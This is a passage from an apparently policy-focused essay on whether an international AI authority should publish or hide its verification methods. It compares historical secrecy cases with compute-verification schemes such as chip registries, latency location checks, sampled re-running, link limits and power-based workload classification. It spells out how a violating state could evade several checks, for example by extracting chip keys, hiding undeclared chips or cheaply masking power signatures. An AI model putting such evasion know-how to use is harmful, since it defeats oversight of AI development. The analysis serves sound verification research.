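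The cipher in the MIFARE Classic, a chip for travel cards and office doors, stayed secret for about as long. Philips introduced the chip in 1994. In December 2007 Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz announced that they had recovered most of the cipher from the chip itself, and a few months later a group at Radboud University Nijmegen in the Netherlands worked out all of it by another method. About a billion cards were in circulation by then, including London's Oyster card. The manufacturer, by this time called NXP, asked a Dutch court to stop the Nijmegen group from publishing. The court refused in July 2008, reasoning that any damage came from the sale of a flawed chip and not from the article about it. An authority that wanted to stop researchers from publishing would need courts to rule in its favor in every country where they worked.

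These designs took 12 and 13 years to become public, but some intelligence services may have learned them much earlier, since a service that had opened a phone in 1992 would not have announced it. The groups that published the designs were small and had modest budgets, which suggests that the secrets lasted mainly because nobody had tried hard to uncover them. A state that wanted to train a forbidden model would try hard from the day the authority installed a sensor in its data centre. The Clipper chip was built to resist this kind of analysis, and its cipher stayed out of the public literature until the NSA released it. But few people had bought the chip, so its record does not show how long such a chip would resist a determined state.

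### Using a secret to accuse someone

The owner of a secret method can also reveal it by using its results in public, as British governments did with Soviet telegrams in the 1920s. In 1923 the foreign secretary, Lord Curzon, quoted intercepted messages in a formal protest to Moscow. The Soviet government changed its codes, and British codebreakers broke the new ones. In May 1927 the police raided ARCOS, a Soviet trading company in London, and found little of the evidence of spying they had hoped for. The prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, still had to justify breaking off diplomatic relations, so he read decoded telegrams aloud in the House of Commons. Moscow then moved its diplomatic messages to one-time pads, which use each key only once and are unbreakable if the sender follows the rules. For years, British codebreakers could read hardly any important Soviet diplomatic traffic.

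The harm from an accusation therefore depends on how easily the accused can change its behaviour. The Soviet foreign ministry needed only new pads. A state that learns the authority found its data centre from the heat of the cooling equipment has to rebuild the cooling or build the next data centre elsewhere.

A single picture can reveal how good an instrument is. In August 2019 President Trump posted an American photograph of an Iranian launch site where a rocket had just exploded. Amateur satellite watchers soon worked out which satellite had taken it, a later KH-11, and estimated that it could pick out details about ten centimetres across. Ambassador Wisner had reduced that risk in 1995 by taking his photograph away with him.

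The authority could avoid some of this by using its secret methods only to decide where to look. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was building a secret uranium enrichment plant at Fordow, near Qom. American officials said they had known about it for years. Iran, apparently aware that others had found the plant, had declared it in a letter to the IAEA a few days earlier. IAEA inspectors could see the plant for themselves when they visited in October, so the three governments did not have to publish how they had found it. The same approach should work for an undeclared data centre, but less well for a training run that finished months ago, unless the chips or logs preserved some trace of it.

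### The secret that lasted

The Allies' reading of German Enigma messages is the best-known example of a secret that survived constant use. Polish mathematicians broke the German army's version of the Enigma cipher machine at the end of 1932 and gave their methods to Britain and France in July 1939. Germany relied on the machine until its defeat in 1945. Most of the British public first heard about the codebreaking in 1974, when F.W. Winterbotham, a former intelligence officer, published *The Ultra Secret*.

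The codebreakers worked in Britain, where no German engineer could examine their equipment. Commanders who received the decoded messages had orders not to act on them unless the enemy could explain the action in some other way. Before attacking a supply convoy in the Mediterranean, for example, the British often sent an aircraft to fly over it, so that the crews would think the aircraft had found them. The Allies could also sink a ship without explaining how they had found it or convincing a parliament or a neutral government that their information was right.

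German overconfidence also helped keep the secret. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, suspected more than once that the Allies were reading his signals, but his experts assured him that the cipher was safe and found other explanations, such as radar. In February 1942 the navy nevertheless gave its U-boats a stronger version of the machine, and the British could not read their messages for about ten months. Germany did this as part of a general tightening of security, without having discovered the secret, and a similar tightening could defeat any of the authority's methods for a time.

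Even this secret leaked. John Cairncross, who worked at the British codebreaking centre Bletchley Park in 1942 and 1943, gave decoded German messages to the Soviet Union, which was fighting Germany and had no reason to pass the secret on. A similar leak from the authority might go straight to a violator.

The authority could follow the wartime rule about cover explanations, for example by using inspections to confirm a tip. It could not stay completely silent, though, because it would have to show other governments some evidence whenever it accused a state.

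### What AI changed in 2026

Companies usually sell programs as machine code, which a computer can run but a person can hardly read, and keep secret the source code their programmers wrote. Reconstructing source code from machine code used to take specialists a great deal of time. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview could do much of this work. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers gave the model a program without its source code and had it write a plausible reconstruction. They then gave it both the reconstruction and the original program and asked it to find flaws. They report that it found serious ones in closed-source browsers and operating systems, and in the built-in software of smartphones.

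This is a company's account of its own product. Outsiders could not check its claims about closed programs when they appeared, because nobody had yet repaired the flaws and made them public. Carlini and colleagues did publish cryptographic fingerprints of two of the withheld reports, so readers can later confirm that Anthropic had them in April.

If the account is right, secrets in software will not last as long as A5/1's did. A5/1 stayed secret until a skilled person decided to study it, and an AI model can be used to study every program its user has a copy of. An authority that installed monitoring software in a violator's data centre should probably expect the violator to understand it within months, whether or not the authority published the code. The evidence is weaker for designs built into a chip's circuits, as the MIFARE cipher was, because the model worked on programs, not hardware.

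The authority could use the same tools to look for flaws in its own software before installing it. It could do this without publishing anything, so AI also weakens one argument for openness, that secret designs get too little scrutiny. But an AI reviewer that the authority runs itself would not reassure a suspicious member state. Carlini and colleagues expect such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but warn that attackers might have the advantage at first.

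### The 2026 dispute over public code

Some owners of public code reacted by hiding it. Cal.com, which makes appointment-booking software, had published its code for five years but stopped on 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement. Pumfleet (2026), in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, compared open code to giving attackers "the blueprints to the vault", now that AI could search all of it systematically, which people had never had the time or patience to do. He called closing the code an imperfect solution, released a separate version for hobbyists, and hoped the company could one day return to open source.

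The news site It's FOSS objected that Pumfleet treated AI purely as an attacker's tool, when Cal.com could use it to find and fix the same flaws. It also said that the code Cal.com was running had already diverged from its published code. If so, the published code was less useful to attackers than Pumfleet's comparison suggests, though it was also less useful to anyone trying to help.

NHS England, which runs England's health service, went further and ordered its staff to make all their code repositories, the online folders that hold a program's code and its history, private by default from 11 May. A team that wanted to keep one public had to show an exceptional need and get an engineering board's approval. According to Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns*, the order warned that public repositories could expose design decisions and configuration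 details to AI models that can take in code on a large scale, and named Mythos as an example. A spokesperson said the restriction was temporary, while NHS England assessed the new models. Saif Abed, a security consultant, called it a sensible temporary step, but he expected a published assessment of the threat and a funded plan to follow.

NHS England had some concrete grounds for concern. *Open by Default After AI* (2026), a critical account on the Open Source Security Foundation's website, says NHS England acted after receiving reports of flaws found through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for giving selected organisations early access to Mythos for defensive work. But AI may not have been the only reason. NHS England had already taken its open source policy pages offline in December 2025. It called this routine tidying, but a source told Digital Health News that the reasons were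 security and a lack of capacity to maintain open source software (*NHS England quietly removes open source policy web pages*).

The Free Software Foundation Europe, a campaign group, replied in *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026) that closing the code would not protect anything, because attackers could still study the running systems and any copies of the code. It added that independent experts would lose the chance to report problems. Outsiders had already made copies. Hackaday's *The Code The British Government Doesn't Want You To See (Any More)* (2026) describes an archive of withdrawn government code collected by one man, known as Jonty. Most of it was mundane, such as parts of websites and scripts for statistical reports.

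On 14 May the Government Digital Service and the science ministry published guidance called *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. They advised departments to keep their code open by default. They argued that most of the risk comes from flaws and slow repairs, and that publishing code does not create flaws. They said publication only "modestly" reduces attackers' uncertainty and speeds up their analysis, but accepted that AI might increase this effect, especially where maintenance is poor. Under the guidance, a department that wants to close some code should write down who the attacker is, what publication would add and how harm would follow, and should review the decision regularly. A department that cannot maintain a system safely should repair or retire it instead of hiding the code.

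The guidance did not name NHS England, but Terence Eden, a former government technologist who had helped write the health service's open source policies, read it as a rebuke. He wrote in *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source* (2026) that NHS England had closed nearly 200 repositories by then. OpenSSF found counts ranging from nearly 200 to more than 850.

NHS England does not appear to have changed course. On 23 November, Näder (2026) wrote in *Public code does not stay public by itself* that about a third of the repositories of four NHS-related organisations had disappeared from public view since May, at least 152 of them since the start of September. Näder works for the Free Software Foundation Europe, so this is a campaigner's count, but the foundation links to a public list of the missing repositories.

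Neither side based its argument on measured attacks. OpenSSF complained that NHS England had published no threat model and no evidence that closure deprived attackers of any real advantage. The Government Digital Service attributed its view of the risk to "user research" and gave no figures for how much publication helps an attacker. Its word "modestly" is a judgment about websites and booking systems that owners can repair within days. Sealed sensors that take four years to replace are closer to the poorly maintained systems for which the same officials expected publication to matter more.

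The two sides also disagree about which choice is easier to undo. An organisation can publish secret code later, but it cannot recall copies of code it has already published. The Government Digital Service thinks secrecy is hard to reverse in practice, because teams that no longer expect outside readers stop keeping their code fit to publish, and publishing it safely eventually takes too much work. An authority could reduce that problem by writing its software for publication from the start and setting a release date.

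### Programs and facts

Even the officials who defended openness wanted to keep some things secret. They advise departments to remove security thresholds, the internal names and addresses of computers, and administrators' entry points from public code where these would make an attack materially easier. The government's standard for public services also lets teams keep code closed if the code protects against fraud. Fraud detection is the government work most like an AI authority's, because the people it is meant to catch would read the code to learn what not to do.

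The evidence from 2026 concerns programs that an attacker can copy and study at leisure. It is much less relevant to facts that are not in the program, such as an informant's name or the position of a hidden sensor. If the authority kept informants' names out of its software, an attacker who analysed it could not find out which data-centre engineer had been talking to the authority's staff.

Facts of this kind still get out in older ways, such as betrayal by an insider. In the early 1970s the American navy secretly attached a recording device to a Soviet military telephone cable on the floor of the Sea of Okhotsk. It worked for about eight years. Ronald Pelton, a former NSA employee with large debts, told the Soviet embassy in Washington about it in January 1980, and Soviet ships recovered the device the following year. The Americans learned who had betrayed it only in 1985, from a Soviet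 defector. AI would not have changed Pelton's motive, but it might help a thief break into the computers where an agency keeps such facts, since the flaws that Anthropic reported were in the browsers and operating systems that offices use.

How long a fact stays secret also depends on whether the violator can observe it. A state can search its own data centre for a sensor, but it cannot search another country's files. It cannot observe an informant's name directly either, but an accusation can help it work out who the informant is. If the authority accuses a state of something that only four of the state's officials knew, the state can narrow its search to those four, however well the authority guards its files.

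## Methods that still work on a violator who knows them

The authority could worry less about leaks if it relied mainly on methods that violators can't evade even after reading about them. It can find these methods by returning to the earlier test and asking what a violator who had the complete manual would do differently. If acting on the manual would be very expensive, the authority loses little by publishing it.

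*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) already examines ten methods, from satellite images to reports sent by the chips themselves, and discusses how a state might evade them. Any government could think of its examples, such as building underground or using older chips, so an authority that admitted the same weaknesses would tell a violator nothing new.

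None of the AI methods has yet faced a state trying to defeat it. Two methods from arms control have, or have at least operated for decades while governments knew exactly how they worked.

### Uranium particles at Kalaye Electric

The IAEA has used environmental sampling routinely since the mid-1990s. Processing uranium releases particles too small to see, which settle on floors, pipes and machines. Inspectors wipe these surfaces with cotton cloths and send the cloths to laboratories in several countries. The laboratories can measure what share of the uranium in a single particle is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. The share is about 0.7% in natural uranium, so a particle with a much higher share came from enriched material. Scrubbing a floor removes particles but cannot change the share in those that remain.

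The IAEA had explained all this publicly before it asked to take samples at the Kalaye Electric Company's workshop in Tehran. In June, the IAEA (2003) reported that Iran had admitted making parts there for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but denied ever using nuclear material in them. Iranian officials had kept inspectors out of one building in March, saying they had no keys, and in July they refused to allow sampling. When they allowed it in August, the inspectors noticed that the premises had changed considerably since March. Iran said it was turning a storage facility into a laboratory. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) warned that the changes might make the sampling less accurate.

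The samples still contained particles of both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that did not match anything Iran had declared. The agency told Iran about them on 16 September. In a letter dated 21 October, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye with uranium gas, according to the IAEA's November report under the same title (2003). The tests had used 1.9 kg of gas that Iran had earlier said was missing because of leaking valves.

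Iran was under other pressure besides the particles. The agency's centrifuge experts had already concluded that Iran could not have built such advanced machines without testing them on uranium gas, and the agency's governing board had set an end-of-October deadline for answers. But Iran had denied the tests since February, and changed its account within five weeks of seeing the laboratory results. It had also admitted to other secret experiments that August, after an analysis of waste revealed a uranium compound it claimed never to have made.

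Inspectors who find a particle must still work out where it came from. Iran said that it had never enriched uranium beyond 1.2% in centrifuges and that the more highly enriched particles had arrived on imported parts. The IAEA was sceptical in its February 2004 report, because particles enriched to 36% had come almost entirely from one room at Kalaye and the imported parts carried only negligible traces of such material. By 2005, after examining parts from Pakistan, the agency thought that the evidence on balance supported Iran's account of most of the highly enriched particles. The samples had shown within weeks that Iran's declaration was incomplete, but the agency needed about two more years to explain them.

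A state that knows the detection method can prepare an alternative explanation for what inspectors find. After inspectors found uranium particles at three undeclared sites in 2019 and 2020, Iran replied in 2025 that its security services had found signs of sabotage. Governments can judge such an excuse more easily if the method is public, because scientists outside the agency can say whether sabotage would leave those particles.

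A violator can also remove the surfaces that the particles have settled on. The IAEA (2025) saw no value in returning to a fourth site, Lavisan-Shian in Tehran, because Iran had levelled it so thoroughly. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2025), a research group in Washington, Iran cleared the site in late 2003 and early 2004 and refused to let inspectors examine the rubble. The clearance defeated the sampling, but it was visible in satellite images, which the institute published and the IAEA used to ask for access. Knowing about the method helped Iran, but only by destroying a site, which drew attention to it.

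Syria's attempt at concealment gained it more time. In 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria had secretly built at Dair al Zour. Syria denied any undeclared nuclear work and later cleared the site, according to the Arms Control Association's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*. In 2024 the IAEA sampled three locations linked to the reactor and found processed uranium, according to the association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 1 September that excavation had since uncovered cooling equipment, which the IAEA found consistent with a reactor.

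The uranium was still there 17 years after the bombing, but inspectors could not collect it until Syria let them in. Keeping the IAEA's method secret would not have fixed this, because a state can refuse entry without understanding the method. Late proof can still be useful against a nuclear programme, since a bomb needs material that takes years to make, but proof of a forbidden training run might arrive long after the violator had copied the model.

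### The seismic network and North Korea

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, but its monitoring network is mostly built and running. The treaty lists every station with its latitude and longitude. The plan includes 170 seismic stations, which record vibrations in the ground. Other stations detect low-frequency sound in the air and the oceans, or collect radioactive particles and gases. Member states can receive the data.

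A state planning a banned nuclear test can look up the seismic station nearest its test site and how seismologists recognise an explosion. An earthquake happens when blocks of rock slide past each other, while an explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the two produce different mixtures of seismic waves. But the state still has to release the energy of a nuclear bomb into the ground, and the waves pass through other countries.

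North Korea tested nuclear weapons six times between 2006 and 2017, and the network detected every test. The first was small, probably less than a kiloton, and the network was far from complete, but more than 20 of its seismic stations recorded the blast. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon gas that probably came from it. More than 90 seismic stations recorded the third test, in 2013, and stations in Japan detected xenon 55 days afterwards. Xenon evidence is less dependable because the gas has to leak out of the rock, and the network found none after the 2009 test.

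This record shows how sensitive the network is, but it is weaker evidence of how well the network would detect a hidden test, because North Korea announced all six of its tests. A state could try to muffle a test in a large underground cavity, a method scientists have discussed openly since the late 1950s. In 1966 the United States set off a small nuclear device in a cavity left by an earlier explosion in Mississippi, and the signal was about 70 times weaker than normal. But a larger bomb needs a larger cavity, and digging a large one in secret is a major project. The violator would also have to keep radioactive gas from escaping. The network therefore leaves some doubt about very small explosions, whether or not the positions of its stations are public.

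The host country usually runs the station on its territory, which creates another weakness. In August 2019 an explosion during work on a Russian missile killed five nuclear engineers. Within days, several Russian stations that monitor radioactivity stopped sending data. Russia could withhold its own measurements, but the other members could see the gap. A gap in seismic data would matter less, because stations in neighbouring countries and thousands of seismometers run by earthquake researchers would still record the blast.

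### Counting chips from factory to data centre

A training run needs thousands of specialised chips, which someone must make, ship, house and supply with electricity. An authority can track those chips much as the IAEA tracks uranium, even though a training run does not release gas or shake the ground as a nuclear test can.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 IAEA tools for use on AI. One is an itemised list of nuclear material that each facility must send to the agency. The agency compares the list with what its inspectors find. The AI version would list all chips and other hardware in a data centre. Suppose that factories have shipped 100,000 chips to a country since the registry began. Its data centres declare 97,000, and its records show that 2,000 have been exported or destroyed. The authority then asks where the other 1,000 are.

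A violator that reads this procedure learns that it must make the figures agree. But the factory may be in another country and the shipping company in a third, and either may refuse to change its records. The violator could instead declare all 98,000 chips that should still be there and keep 1,000 of them somewhere else. The random count of serial numbers described earlier is meant to catch this.

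The balance works less well if the same state controls the factory and the data centre, because it can leave chips out of both sets of records. The authority would then need its own inspectors at the factory. Wasil and colleagues include factory inspections among their ten methods for this purpose.

Whether the authority publishes or hides its method makes no difference for chips that never entered the registry, such as those smuggled in or made at an undeclared factory. In 2025 researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. This wide range shows how little outsiders know about the number of chips already missing from official records.

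A state could also leave chips out of its first declaration. Every later balance would then look correct but omit the same chips. Laboratory analysis can sometimes expose a false first declaration of nuclear material. In 1992, IAEA samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. But inspecting the registered chips would not reveal the missing ones, so the authority would need whistleblowers or intelligence to find them.

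Scher and Thiergart thought that counting could begin at once if governments admitted inspectors. Krawec rated the feasibility of hardware lists as low for now, because they need a central body with the power to demand them. These judgments are compatible, since the first concerns the technique and the second the politics. A world AI authority would be that central body, if states created it.

### Timing a chip's reply

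Counting tells the authority where a chip was on the day of the inspection. The location check described earlier could tell it roughly where the chip is every hour, by timing the chip's answer to a server. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 2 milliseconds, the query and the answer together covered at most 600 kilometres, so the chip is at most 300 kilometres from the server:

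distance ≤ (speed of light × round-trip time) / 2

Real connections are slower than this because signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, cables take detours, and the chip needs time to compute its answer. These delays make the chip seem further away than it is. A violator can add more delay, but it can't make a distant chip seem close. If a violator moved a chip from Singapore to Johannesburg, about 8,700 kilometres away, a server in Singapore could not get an answer in less than 58 milliseconds, even at the speed of light.

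The authority could publish the formula, the software and the address of every server without weakening this limit. Each query would contain a new random number that the chip would have to sign, so the violator could not prepare answers in advance.

The chip's private key is still the weak point. If the violator extracted it, a cheap device in Singapore could answer the queries while the chip worked in Johannesburg.

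Each chip should therefore have its own key. In the Clipper system, anyone who extracted the shared key from one chip would have had it for all of them. With separate keys, a violator that wants to move 10,000 chips has to break into all of them. If the authority learned that a violator had stolen a key, it could remove that key from its register and count the chip as missing until the owner brought it in. This is more work than changing a password, but much less than redesigning the system.

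Engineers disagree more about the chips than governments do about the physics. Scher and Thiergart expected sufficiently secure chips to take at least two years from late 2024. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, security features inside chips still faced unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges in 2025, including suppliers that one side does not trust, and existing chips may need replacing. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* is a working draft posted online. Its author would not rely on any chip made by a rival, even after inspecting it, and doubts that engineers will soon be able to make hardware fully tamper-proof against a leading state. In 2025 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, developed software that can estimate a chip's location from signal delays, but customers choose whether to install it, so it was not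 built to resist a hostile owner.

Even with perfect keys, the check would only place a chip within a 300-kilometre circle, which can contain many buildings. The owner could move the chip to an undeclared site in the same city and still pass, or leave it in place and run a forbidden job. If the owner disconnects the chip, it sends no reply, and the authority would have to send someone to look. A state whose chips often fail for innocent reasons could wear down the authority's inspectors.

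### Re-running a random sample

To learn what declared chips are doing, the authority could ask each data centre for records of its work and repeat some of them. In *SciCheck*, as described earlier, a forger who made up a tenth of a training run had less than a 5% chance of surviving 29 checks. If only 1% of the records are false, each random check has a 99% chance of drawing a genuine one, and the chance that 300 checks all do so is

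0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.05, or 5%.

The number of checks needed depends mainly on the share of false records. Three hundred checks work about as well for a data centre with 100 million records as for one with 100,000. To detect false records that make up 0.1% of the total with the same confidence, the authority would need about 3,000 checks.

The authority therefore has to decide how much hidden work it can tolerate. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, 1% of the work equals 1,000 chips running all the time. That might be too little to matter at one site but worth hiding at each of 50 sites.

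*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which, as in *SciCheck*, the operator has to commit to its records before the authority draws the sample. Simple devices copy the traffic between chips and reduce it to cryptographic fingerprints, short codes that change if the data change. The authority receives only the fingerprints, and the operator keeps the data, which would no longer match if altered. Later the authority names a random selection, and the operator must enter the corresponding data into a sealed computer room that reveals only whether the work complied.

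A violator with the full design would know everything except the selection. The draft acknowledges that the violator could also practise attacks on a replica, but argues that it would have to defeat every layer of protection at once, every time, while the authority needs to catch it only once. As with repeated inspections, this works only if the failures are independent.

Repeating a calculation is also harder than it sounds, because AI chips can give slightly different results for the same job. If the checker accepts small differences, some false records may pass. If it recognises a false record only half the time, it needs about 600 checks instead of 300, and even those won't catch a forger that has learned to stay within the permitted difference.

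A mismatch can also have an innocent cause, such as a cosmic ray flipping a single digit or a fault in the evaluation software. A violator that knew this could blame every mismatch on a malfunction. The draft therefore recommends that states test the system for typical false alarms and agree in advance on how an investigation proceeds. Publishing the error rates would let other governments judge whether one state has an implausible number of accidents.

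There are different claims about when sampled re-running could begin:

- The draft requires a system that its users could deploy within weeks or months, built from existing components and costing less than 10% of the hardware it monitors. But it has no results from a working system.
- Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation in 2025 but could after five years of serious effort. They would need special hardware in the data centres and a computing facility that both sides had verified.
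- *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects violators to be able to get round methods based on chips or attached devices until researchers make substantial progress.

Much of the gap between the estimates of months and years comes from different definitions of "finished". Harack and colleagues deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, such as that training could be split between distant sites with little loss and that treaties might cover even secret military uses. The draft also assumes hostile states, but it relies on guards and inspectors to protect equipment that engineers cannot yet make tamper-proof. Scher and Thiergart called the shared facility "a tall order". It is also unclear whether rivals could ever trust the same computers.

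Even if the facility existed, the checks would not cover unrecorded work, so the authority would still have to account for the remaining chip-hours. A violator could also describe genuine work falsely, and the calculation would still reproduce perfectly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists detecting code and data designed to fool these checks as an open research problem.

### Limiting the links between chips

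The authority could also restrict what a group of chips can do. Developers usually train a large model on thousands of chips, which must repeatedly exchange adjustments to the model. Answering users' questions takes much less traffic in and out of a group, because the questions and answers are only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to everything else.

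As an invented but plausible example, suppose a model has a trillion adjustable values, each exchange sends one byte per value, and the outside link carries 10 million bytes a second. One exchange would take 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, and a training run with 10,000 exchanges would take about 32 years. But if the 128 chips together wrote 100,000 words a second for users, they would use less than a tenth of the link's capacity.

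A violator who knows the exact limit still cannot send more data through the cable. It would have to add another connection, and inspectors can look for one. Unlike workload classification, a link limit does not require inspectors to infer anything from power use. They would not have to read the operator's code either, but they would have to check the wiring regularly and perhaps look for radio signals, which the online draft proposes to monitor with sensors.

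Scher and Thiergart thought that minor changes to existing technology would probably be enough if inspectors had access to the site. But the limit works because training needs a great deal of communication, and researchers are trying to reduce that need for ordinary commercial reasons. In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind reported a training method, tested on fairly small models, that needed 500 times less communication. If it worked equally well for the model in the example, the 32 years would shrink to about 23 days. Harack and colleagues' pessimistic assumption about splitting training between distant sites also implies that the limit would be less effective. The authority could lower the limit, but eventually this would also slow answers to users, starting with services that produce video.

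The online draft raises a different objection, that knowing how much of a data centre's capacity goes to training reveals little about whether it obeys rules on which models it may run and for what purposes. A link limit has the same gap, since it would not stop a group of 128 chips from running a forbidden model that fits inside the group, or from training a small one.

### Traces, record-keepers and keys

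The six methods share three features to varying degrees. The violation leaves a physical trace or runs into a physical limit, someone other than the violator holds part of the evidence, and any secret the method needs is small and replaceable.

| Method | Physical trace or limit | Who holds the evidence | What has to stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental sampling | Enriched particles on surfaces | Laboratories in several countries | The surfaces inspectors will wipe next |
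| Seismic monitoring | Waves through the ground | Stations in many countries | Nothing |
| Chip counting | Chips missing from declared sites | Factories, shippers and inspectors | The serial numbers to be checked |
| Location checks | The speed of light | The authority's servers | The key inside each chip |
| Sampled re-running | Work that does not match its record | The authority, as fingerprints | The records to be drawn |
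| Link limits | The capacity of the cable | Inspectors | The time of the next visit |

Evidence that is hard to avoid leaving often appears only when the violation happens. Before its 1998 nuclear tests, India hid the trucks and cables that American analysts were watching for as a warning. Seismic stations detected the explosions on 11 May, but too late to prevent them. AI chips can provide earlier evidence because a violator needs them before it can start training, so the authority could notice missing chips while there was still time to act.

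The record-keeper has to be someone the violator can't command. A state that could rewrite both the chip factory's records and the data centre's would gain far more from a published detection manual than a state that imported its chips.

Harack and colleagues list "transparent infrastructure; secret test content" among their best practices for verification, which is the middle position again. The methods in the table fit it reasonably well. The chip's key fits least well, because the authority may never learn that someone has extracted it, and replacing it may require access to the chip. The seismic network comes closest to needing no key.

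A method can also be ineffective even if publication doesn't weaken it. Counting declared chips never detects an unregistered one, whether or not the violator has read the manual. The authority should therefore ask for each method's detection rate against violators who know the method, as well as how far that rate falls below the rate against those who don't.

How hard a method is to evade can change too, even if nobody leaks anything. Rock will carry the waves from an explosion in 2050 as it does now, but a new training technique could make a link limit useless within a year. If the authority adopted such a limit, it would have to test it against each new training method and publish the results, so that member states knew when to stop relying on it.

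## Methods that weaken once they are known

A link limit works because a training run needs the cable. Many other methods rely on a correlate, a sign that usually accompanies a violation but that the violator could do without, such as a rhythm in a data centre's power use. A violator that learns which correlate the authority watches can change it and go on training.

The economist Charles Goodhart observed the same problem in British monetary policy in 1975, when he remarked that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once officials use it for control. Patterns that are easier to fake collapse faster. A violator can fairly easily smooth out fluctuations in its power use, but it cannot train a large model without a great deal of electricity. Total consumption is therefore harder to fake, although many legitimate data centres use just as much.

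### Gaming a published rule

*Strategic Classification*, a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and three other computer scientists, describes this problem as a game. A "Jury" publishes a rule that sorts people by features it can measure. A "Contestant" who knows the rule may change his features before the Jury sees them, and does so if a favourable verdict is worth more to him than the money or effort it takes. The Jury wants to judge him by his original features. In the paper's example, the number of books in a child's home predicts success at school. If a school chose its pupils by that number, parents could buy books that nobody read.

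Suppose the authority gives each data centre a score from 0 to 100 for how strongly its power use rises and falls in the pattern of a training run. Honest sites' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 50, and those of sites with secret training runs from 50 to 100. While nobody outside the authority knows about the score, it can flag every site above 50 and make no mistakes.

Suppose the authority publishes the rule. Smoothing the power supply costs an operator $1 million for each point it takes off the score, and avoiding a flag is worth $30 million to any operator. Every violator with a score above 50 and up to 80 pays to bring it down to 50, and the authority misses 60% of all violators.

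Hardt and colleagues propose lowering the threshold to allow for gaming. If the authority flags every site above 20, a violator would have to spend more than $30 million to get below the threshold, so none does and the authority catches them all. An honest site with a score of 45 pays $25 million to reach 20. The authority again makes no mistakes, but 60% of honest operators now pay an average of $15 million each to avoid being flagged.

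This works because violators and honest operators value a clean result equally. If a clean result is worth $60 million to violators and $30 million to honest operators, a line at 20 misses 60% of violators. A line at 5 misses 30% of them and flags 30% of honest sites, which cannot afford to get below it. A forbidden model is probably worth far more to a state than a clean record is to a cloud company, so the authority should expect unequal values like these.

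The authority would also need to know what a disguise costs. Hardt and colleagues showed how to efficiently compute a nearly optimal rule when the costs have a fairly simple structure, but proved that the problem is computationally intractable in general. In practice, the authority would have to pay engineers to try disguises, and to try again whenever disguises became cheaper.

### The price of opacity

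Hiding the rule can also cause mistakes. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Ganesh Ghalme and four colleagues considered an operator that designs its rule for people who will respond to it, then keeps it secret. People try to work out the rule from other people's results and respond to their guess. Ghalme and colleagues called the resulting increase in errors, compared with publishing the same rule, the "price of opacity". They identified conditions in which secrecy increases errors, so the operator would do better to publish.

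In the example, suppose the authority flags sites above 20 but keeps this threshold secret, and everyone guesses that it is 50. Honest operators see no reason to smooth their power use, so the authority flags 60% of them. With 1,000 honest sites, that means 600 false accusations. If the authority had published the threshold, it would have accused no honest sites and still caught every violator.

The comparison is between hiding and publishing the same rule. Keeping the original line of 50 secret would work best in this example for as long as violators knew nothing about it, because the authority would also make no mistakes and would place no burden on honest operators. Ghalme and colleagues also counted every error equally, whereas an authority might accept many false alarms to catch one more violator. Their result matters most where the authority needs honest operators to keep their sites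 free of suspicious signs, because it has to tell them what those signs are.

### Workload classification

Workload classification relies heavily on signals that correlate with the kind of work chips are doing. Thousands of chips in a large training run compute in step and then pause to exchange results, so the site's power draw can jump by tens of megawatts within seconds. Training also keeps chips busy for weeks, while demand from users' questions rises and falls with the time of day. With more access, the authority could add readings of network traffic, memory use and temperature. A program would learn from labelled examples which combinations of readings go with which kind of work.

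In 2022 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released labelled readings from thousands of jobs on their own supercomputer and challenged others to use them to identify the type of model behind each job. Nobody running those jobs was trying to hide anything. Scher and Thiergart judged this method of identification difficult to use against a well-resourced state, which could alter its work until the signals looked innocent.

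By a rough calculation, the disguise described earlier, giving idle chips pointless work, would be cheap. Suppose a run draws 100 megawatts while its chips compute and 50 megawatts during pauses, which take up a tenth of the time. Filling the pauses adds an average of 5 megawatts, which costs about $860,000 over 90 days at $80 per megawatt-hour. In the earlier example with 400 sites, halving the detection rate meant 100 extra inspections a year, so the violator could impose that burden for less than $1 million.

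Honest companies have begun to remove the same signal. In August 2025 engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia explained in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* that the swings in power use can damage equipment and disturb the electricity grid. Their remedies included extra work to fill the pauses, controls inside the chips, and batteries. PyTorch, which many developers use to build models, already had a setting that makes chips do pointless arithmetic for this purpose. Nvidia also built power smoothing into its GB300 systems in 2025, and said it could reduce peak demand on the grid by up to 30%. A flat power reading from such a system is therefore no longer a reason for suspicion, and a violator may get the disguise already built into its hardware.

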